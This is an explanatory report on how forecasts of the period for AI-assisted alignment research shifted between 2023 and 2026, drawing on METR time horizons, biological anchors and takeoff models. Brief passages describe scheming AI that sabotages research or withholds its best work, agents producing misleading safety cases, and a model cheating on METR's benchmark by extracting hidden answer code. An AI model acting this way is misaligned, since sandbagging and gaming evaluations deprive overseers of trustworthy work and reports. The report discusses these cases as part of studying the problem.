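# How forecasts of the period for AI-assisted alignment research changed, 2023 to 2026

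## What the window is and how its dates are forecast

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers intend, and of how to tell when a system does not. Many plans for AI safety rely on AI systems to do a large share of that research. These plans need a window, meaning a period in which the systems are good enough at research to be useful but cannot yet cause a catastrophe that people are unable to stop. Nobody knows when the window will open (or whether it already has), when it will close, or how long it will last. Since 2023, several well-known forecasters have changed their dates for it, and some have moved them both earlier and later. One group of these forecasters wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. The others are researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and staff at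 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy.

### Using AI to make AI safe

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced an October 2025 interview by saying that every major AI company has the same safety plan, which is to use AI to work out how to make AI safe once it becomes very powerful and dangerous. His guest was Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who spent years at Open Philanthropy and has since joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra conceded that the plan sounds crazy but defended it by pointing out that police use cars against criminals who use cars, and that computers detect attacks carried out by other computers. In her version of the plan, each generation of AI systems helps people control and align the next. She worries mostly about time, because she thinks the window could last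 a year or less. Wiblin also worries about whether companies will follow through, because none has said what percentage of its AI labour it would move to safety work.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the idea more fully in a 2025 series of essays on the alignment problem, which he wrote while at Open Philanthropy. He uses "AI for AI safety" to mean the general project of using AI labour to improve civilisation's capacity to handle that problem. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discusses the application he considers especially important, automating alignment research, as does his April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He starts from a capability feedback loop, in which better AI systems speed up the work of building still better ones, and a safety feedback loop, in which they speed up the work of keeping such systems safe.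 He is most frightened by a scenario in which the capability loop runs at full speed while the safety loop still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow. In that scenario, the humans run out of time unless the remaining safety problem turns out to be small or developers hold back.

Carlsmith's target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he adapts from Jan Leike. It means AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that this is a better goal than having humans solve the whole problem unaided. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence, they could also build the MVP and would then have much faster help with the remaining work. They may also be able to build the MVP even if they could never build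 the superintelligence directly. Humans could still supervise the research, intervening only when they find a problem.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, since such an AI would eventually face the alignment problem itself. So for at least some period before a loss of control, somebody probably has AI systems that could do the work. This argument supports the existence of a window but doesn't estimate its length, which could be as short as three weeks. It also concerns what the systems are capable of, and their developers may not be able to get that work from them. An AI that schemes, meaning one that pursues power of its own while hiding the fact, might sabotage the research or withhold its best work.

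Even if AIs aren't scheming, someone has to judge whether their research is good. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, where experiments give feedback, and less so about conceptual work, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it. He would automate the empirical research first and use it to test methods for checking the conceptual work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They argue that alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so research agents with no hostile intent could produce a convincing safety case for a misaligned system. If they are right, even a long window could yield little research that anyone should trust.

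### Opening, closing, width and lead time

The opening date is when AI starts to do a large share of alignment research. The closing date is when people can no longer safely manage the most capable systems. Two lengths follow from these. Width is the time between the opening date and the closing date, and lead time is the time from the forecast to the opening date. With *t* for the day of the forecast, *O* for the opening and *C* for the closing:

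width = *C* − *O*  
lead time = *O* − *t*

Lead time and width are worth separating because either can change without the other, as an invented example shows. In January 2026 a forecaster expects the window to open in January 2028 and close in January 2030, which gives two years of lead time and two years of width. If she then decides that AI progress is slower than she thought and makes both dates two years later, the lead time doubles to four years but the width is still two. If she instead moves only the closing date, to January 2032, the lead time stays at two years and the width doubles to four.

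People would ordinarily call both revisions "longer timelines", but they help in different ways. Lead time is useful for jobs that take humans years whatever the AI can do, such as securing a data centre or passing a law. Width determines how long people can use capable AI labour to work on alignment. Lead time also shrinks as time passes, so a forecaster who repeats the same opening date a year later has a year less of it, even though she hasn't changed her mind. Policy can also move the closing date, since a deliberate slowdown by developers or governments, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint, would widen the window if it came after the opening.

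### The milestones that stand in for the window

Forecasters seldom publish the window directly. They publish dates for capability milestones, and readers have to derive the window from two of those dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who compare their "timelines" are often talking about different events.

Most of the milestones below come from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027. Its current definitions are in the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The milestones are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

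| Milestone | What it requires | Use as a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Early opening |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | AI does the company's coding as well as its best coders, faster and in many copies | Opening, in the 2025 forecasts |
| AI R&D parity | A company would rather lose its human researchers than return to 2020-era AI | Opening |
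| Full AI R&D automation | AI does all the research and engineering; losing the humans would barely slow the company | Late opening |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Early closing |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Late closing |

SC is the older term, and it is harder to reach than AC. Its 2025 definition compared the AI with a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster, and each existed in 30 copies. AC is the point at which the AI alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done as the human coders would with no AI. A forecaster who switched from SC to AC and kept the same date would therefore, in effect, have made their forecast slightly later.

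The AI Futures Project defines full AI R&D automation by a system it calls the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has "research taste" as well as coding ability. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at interpreting their results. The system must match the company's best researcher at this. TED-AI is the project's version of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given three months of preparation and a large technology company's resources. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), the gap between the system and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

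The coding milestones are convenient but rather crude stand-ins for the opening of the window. Coding is only part of alignment research, and an AI that writes all of a company's software may still choose poor experiments. Carlsmith's alignment MVP would also need research taste and conceptual skill, which puts it nearer to full AI R&D automation than to AC. But AI can help a good deal before any of these milestones, so the window opens gradually and any single date for its opening is a convention. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work on AI research probably explained most of the increase.

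The milestones are a poorer guide to when the window closes than to when it opens. Whether people can manage a system depends on its motives and the safeguards around it as well as its ability, and none of the milestones measures motives or safeguards. People might be unable to manage a badly aligned system even before TED-AI, and might work safely with a well-aligned one long after. The AI Futures Project also warns that the step from AI research skill to general ability, which it uses to date TED-AI and ASI, is very rough. In practice, the window can be read broadly, as running from AC to ASI, or narrowly, as running from full AI R&D automation to TED-AI. A revised forecast can change one of these periods a lot and the other very little.

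### How METR measures a time horizon

The most common evidence for the opening date is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmark scores had become hard to interpret. A model's score might rise from 40% to 70% on a test without anyone knowing what this meant for real work. The time horizon instead expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people.

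METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

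The last step turns the successes and failures into a single number. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success as a function of the logarithm of the human time, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes in its account of the method. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp[*β*(log₂ *t* − log₂ *h*)])

where *t* is the length of the task, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% time horizon is the point further up the curve where the model succeeds four times in five, and a little algebra puts it 1.39/*β* doublings below *h*. With an invented steepness of 0.6 that comes to about 2.3 doublings, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two. Forecasters who care about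 dependable automation tend to prefer the 80% figure. METR finds that both have grown along very similar trends.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human would need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to an engineer who knows the code base, and so would take longer. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential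 trends but widely different horizons.

### The readings and the three doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite it published that month with 228 tasks, up from 170. The figures for the first five models below come from that revision. Cotra (2026) reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
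|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026; METR added it in May | at least 16 hours | beyond reliable measurement |

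METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, after the January figures came out, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

Several estimates of how fast the horizon is growing come from METR's data. Over the whole period since 2019, it has doubled about every seven months (196 days). Kwa and colleagues already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, and METR's work on other domains suggested that the new doubling time might be four months. The January 2026 revision gave 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

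A forecaster can move the opening date by a year and a half by changing the year in which the trend line starts. Getting from Opus 4.5's horizon to tasks of one working month, or about 167 hours, takes about five doublings. That is 2.7 years at 196 days per doubling, 1.8 years at 131 days, and 1.2 years at 89 days.

The fastest figure calls for caution because it is based on the fewest models and is partly a result of the new tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The doubling time for models since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131, because the revision lowered the horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models, including GPT-5's by 55%. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in December 2025 that growth may fall back towards the older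 rate, because companies began to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) very quickly in 2024 and cannot keep that up.

A statistical problem also affects every version of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been easier for that reason. The growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 is harder to explain this way because it was entirely above that range. The horizon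 rose by a factor of 5.3 in nine months, doubling in a little under four months. This estimate rests on two noisy points, so it deserves only modest weight, but it favours a doubling time nearer four months than seven.

Growth might also be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project argues that it eventually must be. If some future AI outperforms humans at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. In METR's data up to March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, one form of superexponential growth, but growth could still become superexponential later.

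### Where the measurement runs out

METR's tracker has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires a good number of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of those 31. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

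Cheating adds a second difficulty. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite in June 2026 and, on its standard set-up, detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model so far. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs. It is short if they count as failures and long if they count as successes, and neither figure is quite what a forecaster wants.

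METR has since turned to other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained race to train a small language model and a test of conceptual argument. Its most recent reading is from 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the second half of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff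 considered useful, and they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks look a good deal like alignment research, so a time horizon measured on coding tasks may well suggest too early a date for the window to open.

Measurements from inside companies also suggest a shorter horizon than METR's benchmark does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put a 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours, against 16 or more on METR's suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about present ability and about its growth. The gap in present ability is partly a matter of units, because METR counts the hours a newcomer would need for tidy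 problems, while OpenAI's tasks come from real projects. Naam's point about growth matters more for forecasts, because a constant gap between benchmark and workplace would only delay the opening date by a fixed amount, whereas a widening one would undermine the extrapolation.

### From a trend to a date

To get an opening date from the trend, a forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo has asked whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or of a hundred years, and said that he does not know. The horizon is almost no use for forecasting the closing date. In the AI Futures Project's model, it stops affecting the results once the Automated Coder arrives, and they then depend on research taste and the efficiency of automated coding. Evidence that changes the forecast of one date may therefore leave the other unchanged.

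A forecast date may be a mode, which is the single most likely year, or a median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median usually falls later, because a milestone could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's own probability after adjusting a model's output by judgement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, put his median for AC about a year and a half later than his model's, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model that he had not found.

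The gap between the median opening and closing dates can differ from the median width of the window. In another invented example, three futures are equally likely, and the window runs from 2028 to 2029 in the first, 2031 to 2037 in the second, and 2036 to 2038 in the third. The median opening is 2031 and the median closing is 2037, which are six years apart, but the widths are one, six and two years, so the median width is two. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by giving probabilities for the interval from AC to ASI directly. When a forecaster publishes only two separate dates, the difference between them is only a rough guide to the width.

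## Where the forecasts stood in 2023

Forecasters in 2023 had no time horizons to extrapolate, so they estimated how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI and then worked out when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built the best-known models of this kind at Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, started from both models but arrived at much earlier dates than either Cotra or Davidson.

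### Biological anchors

People had long tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing computers with the brain. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict it for 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. In her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Cotra instead estimated the computation needed to train something like a brain, which is far more than running one requires.

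She was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined in the 2021 AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She measured that impact by economic growth, which would have to become ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Her estimate of the training requirement had three parts. She took a model size from estimates of the brain's computation. She then used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, to find how many training examples a model of that size needs. Finally, she estimated the "effective horizon length", meaning how much experience the model must go through for each example it learns from. Roughly,

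*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute, *F* is the computation the model does per subjective second, *H* is the horizon length in seconds and *D* is the number of examples. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second, whereas someone running a company may wait months or years to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra's median for *H* was several hours, which made training around ten thousand times more expensive than for a language model of the same size. She chose such a long horizon mainly because she thought a transformative AI would have to learn new skills efficiently, and that it could acquire this ability only by practising on many long learning tasks.

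The second half of the model forecast when a developer could afford *C*. Cotra projected how much developers would be willing to spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying these gives effective compute. She put the 2020 price at 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so a billion dollars bought 10²⁶ operations. She assumed that hardware and algorithms would each improve twofold about every two and a half years. By 2040, after eight doublings of each, the same money would buy the equivalent of about 6.6 × 10³⁰ operations.

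Since *C* was uncertain by many factors of ten, the model produced probabilities rather than a single year. It gave about a 46% chance that enough compute would be attainable by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050. The model forecast the date of only one event, so nobody could derive a period for AI-assisted alignment research from it.

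### Cotra's revision of 2022

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward by ten years and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

| Cumulative probability | Date in the 2020 report | Date in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

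The main reason was that she changed her mind about what the AI had to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost all the work of remote employees, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because such a system would speed up the development of the more general one. In her example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems doing that work made them ten times faster, they would need only one.

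This change also weakened the case for a long horizon. A coding AI whose tasks resemble its training data may not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, so Cotra gave more weight to models trained much like language models. She no longer thought the first transformative systems would need to learn efficiently, though she had seen little evidence that training this ability had come to require less compute.

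Other revisions were corrections or responses to events. Cotra had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Deep learning had kept improving with scale and had exceeded forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. In the other direction, she was surprised that language models had so few commercial uses.

One reader of the post objected that computing power limits even small experiments, so replacing human researchers might speed up progress by far less than ten times. This objection applies to nearly every later forecast of how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence.

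Near the end of the post, Cotra wrote that the biggest strategic change she was considering was the prospect of very fast alignment progress, using fairly limited AI systems, in the few months or a year before other systems became able to take over the world. She was unsure how realistic this was. The period she described is very close to the window this report covers.

### Davidson's takeoff model

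Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement and added a forecast of what happens before AI training reaches it. Davidson divided AI research and development, including hardware, into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of those tasks and AI that can do all of them.

The model runs as a loop. Effective compute determines what share of the tasks AI can do. That share, together with the compute available for experiments and for running the AIs, determines how much research gets done. The research improves software efficiency, which raises effective compute and so lets AI do more of the tasks. To turn research into efficiency, Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, a type economists use when ideas get harder to find. In its usual form,

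growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *A* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort, and λ and β are positive constants. With constant effort, growth slows as *A* rises. It can continue or accelerate only if *R* increases fast enough, and AI labour could make that happen.

The time from 20% to 100% automation is the gap in effective compute between them divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. In an invented example, if the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four factors of ten, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years. If automation doubles the pace halfway across, the second half takes one year instead of two, and the whole crossing takes three. AI does most of the research near the end, so this feedback shortens the time between useful and dominant systems by a larger proportion than it shortens the wait for useful ones.

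The 20% point in Davidson's model is an early proxy for the opening of the window, and the 100% point is close to full automation of AI R&D. Superintelligence would come later, so the model's interval covers only part of the window if the window is taken to run until superintelligence. Davidson covered the later period in subsequent work on software-driven takeoff.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, the same year as Cotra's revised median. The agreement is weak corroboration because he used her training requirement and she had drawn on his research for her revision.

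### The same model with newer data

Compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that his model, with data that reflect this, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 2034.

Most of the error seems to have come from underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra and Davidson were fairly accurate about developers' spending and the price of computation, though they ignored the length of training runs. But they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Over a decade, efficiency would rise about 14-fold at 30% a year and about 59,000-fold at 200%.

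Cotra had warned in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Hernandez and Brown had found, in the best measurement available to her, that the computation needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody had yet trained. Her argument was sensible, but it made her estimate less accurate, since even the unadjusted rate, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, would have been much too slow.

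Faster growth in effective compute also shortens the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of tasks. The correction that reduces the lead time therefore also narrows the window, unless the compute gap between those two points is larger than Davidson thought. The correction doesn't change the brain-based training requirement, so the agreement between the re-run and more recent forecasts doesn't test that requirement.

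### The dialogue of November 2023

In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI spent three hours trying to find out why their AI forecasts differed. Oliver Habryka moderated the discussion, which he, Cotra and colleagues published as *AI Timelines*. The main question was when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, or 2027, while Cotra gave 13 years and Erdil 40.

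Being able to replace the jobs is a lower bar than replacing them, but still a demanding one. It resembles TED-AI, so these medians are closer to dates for the end of the period than for its start. Cotra's median had moved three or four years earlier since August 2022, even though the new question was probably harder than her revised definition of transformative AI.

Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed about much of the method, but he thought the training requirement was a few factors of ten lower than she did, partly because he expected a small amount of training on long tasks to be enough after a great deal on short ones. Cotra expected that developers could scale up just by spending more for another three or four years, until training runs cost tens of billions of dollars and further growth depended on building new chip factories. She gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace the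 remote jobs by then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

Part of the gap came from practical difficulties. Cotra pointed out that language models were poor at learning new things on the job and behaved erratically on unusual inputs, and that useful products had arrived later than she expected. None of these problems seemed to her to rule out four years, but each made it less likely. Kokotajlo admitted that he had underestimated such delays. He argued that they should add a few years to a forecast rather than multiply it, because people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, and much less when they extrapolate a trend. He said he could easily imagine AGI in 2025 and had already doubled that wait to allow for delays.

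Erdil's median was much later mostly because he doubted Davidson's approach. He gave it a 50% chance of having captured most of what mattered, and said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he fully trusted it. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. Overall, he put a one-third chance on a wait of more than 75 years. He also expected AI to keep strange weaknesses that would stop it from fully replacing an engineer. He would have changed his mind substantially if an AI trained on other kinds of video game had learned to play a first-person shooter decently in about an hour.

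Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario and asked the others how each stage would change their probability of AGI by 2027.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: it becomes a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays some games well at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
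| Mid-2025: AI roughly doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of one company's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil jumped from 30% to 95% because he took the sixth row to mean that the AI was running the whole company, which he would already count as AGI. If it could do the research but not the other work, he said, he might hardly change his forecast. Cotra found that combination plausible. She expected the first transformative systems to be specialised in coding and research, and to be worse than people at learning unfamiliar things.

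In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI doubles researchers' productivity and about six months after research is almost fully automated. Kokotajlo later said that he had written it as a thought experiment and that his real median was about a year later than the scenario's. But he guessed, in a comment under *AI Timelines*, that AI would become able to replace the remote jobs and able to overpower humanity in the same year, possibly the same month. Cotra expected a more gradual change, with a ramp-up while companies learned to use the first AI engineers, and then a period of a few years in which AI would meet every plausible definition of AGI.

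Another of Kokotajlo's comments indicates roughly when he thought the period might begin. He had ideas for safety experiments, including tests for dangerous capabilities, but he is a philosopher and doesn't write code. He thought AI could probably stand in for the engineers he needed within four years, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Erdil thought it probably couldn't within 15 years. Kokotajlo's forecasts therefore implied that AI able to carry out his safety experiments might arrive only shortly before AI able to overpower everyone.

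Redwood Research's position in 2023 is known mainly from a later recollection. Reviewing the dialogue in early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt recalled that his timelines had been slightly shorter than Cotra's when it took place. He had since moved to about halfway between her view and Kokotajlo's, as measured by the geometric mean, which is about seven years for forecasts of 4 and 13 years.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's earlier medians

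Kokotajlo had once expected AGI to arrive later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his past median forecasts and those of his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
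| July 2022 | no new figure | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | no new figure |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |

The first two figures for Kokotajlo are reconstructed from the probabilities he gave for 2040. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI, so it is a direct forecast of when the period closes. Some of the apparent move from 2050 to 2030 may therefore reflect the change of question. He began serious research on timelines in 2020, when he compared about half a dozen forecasting methods and came to favour Cotra's. He later became much less enthusiastic about the comparison with the brain, which had been one reason to expect a large training requirement. His median then fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI and stayed there, so by January 2024 he had a year less lead time than when he first adopted it.

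Lifland started out much more sceptical. In 2021 he assumed that people who work on AI safety are biased towards early dates, and he stayed close to a conventional median of 2060. He moved his median to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but he thinks it was probably because progress, such as GPT-4, was faster than he expected and because he had thought more about Cotra's revision.

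Other forecasts varied almost as widely. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in October 2022 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a strong version of AGI was 2040. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

### Which inputs were guesses

The training requirement was the largest guess. Changing the horizon length could move it by several factors of ten, and no AI system of the time showed which length was right. Results from agents on long tasks could replace this guess, and the AI Futures Project eventually estimated the requirement from the trend in METR's time horizons instead of from comparisons with the brain. The rate of algorithmic progress could also be measured. In the dialogue, Erdil already estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute about once a year, much faster than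 Cotra had assumed in 2020.

Nobody had good data on how much AI would speed up its own development. Kokotajlo thought his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with an AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra doubted that the first systems that looked like engineers would produce a speedup close to that. Researchers could in principle settle the question by measuring coding uplift at AI companies. Estimates of the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation were harder to replace with evidence, because observing the gap directly would mean waiting until the period for AI-assisted alignment research had largely passed.

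Some evidence from AI agents was just becoming available. A few months before the dialogue, METR had published a pilot study in which agents were starting to complete tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as looking something up or writing a short program. Around the time of the dialogue, Cotra began funding harder tests, with tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours. She expected AI to master them within two to three years, but by early 2025 progress looked about twice as fast as she had expected.

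## From task length to an automation date: Redwood's revisions in 2025 and 2026

METR's time horizons gave forecasters a measured trend to start from, which Cotra and Davidson had lacked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, uses that trend to forecast full automation of AI R&D, a late marker for the start of the period for AI-assisted alignment research. He moved this forecast later during 2025 and earlier again in the first months of 2026. His probabilities are for the capability existing, and he told 80,000 Hours that a company might have it and not yet use it.

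### Counting doublings to a one-month task

In August 2025, Greenblatt started from METR's 80% time horizon and extrapolated it to tasks that take a person a month. He stopped there because he expected automation to start speeding up AI research substantially at about that length, so the old trend would no longer apply. He also thought that longer horizons would be hard to interpret and a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. Beyond that point, he used his judgement to estimate how long it would take to reach AI that fully automates research engineering, which is roughly building and running experiments. He then estimated how much longer it would take to reach AI that can do the rest of the research, including deciding which experiments are worth running.

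The extrapolation is simple arithmetic. If the horizon today is *h* and the target is *H*,

number of doublings = log₂(*H* / *h*)  
wait = number of doublings × doubling time

Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days and concluded that one-month tasks were four years away. Four years allows 8.6 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 390. A working month is about 167 hours, so this implies a starting 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. He also wrote that AI would reach one-month tasks by the start of 2028 only if the doubling time averaged 96 days. About 860 days remained until then, enough for nine doublings, which implies a similar starting horizon.

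Adding his later steps gives a date for full automation.

| Step | Time added | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of about 26 minutes | starting point | August 2025 |
| 80% horizon of one month | 4 years | August 2029 |
| Automated research engineering | about 2 years (median) | August 2031 |
| Full AI R&D automation | about 3 months to 1.5 years | late 2031 to early 2033 |

Greenblatt put the probability of full automation by the start of 2033 at 45%, so his median was a little later than most of that final range. The two are consistent because each step has some chance of taking far longer than its median, and those chances accumulate, making the median of the total later than the sum of the medians.

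METR's data apply directly only to the first step. The nine remaining doublings would take 3.3 years at 135 days each (the rate Greenblatt measured for 2025) or 5.2 years at 210 days each (the historical rate). The other two steps add between 2.25 and 3.5 years with either doubling time, and no comparable trend exists for them. Someone who accepts METR's fastest doubling time and agrees with Greenblatt about the later steps could still expect full automation in the 2030s.

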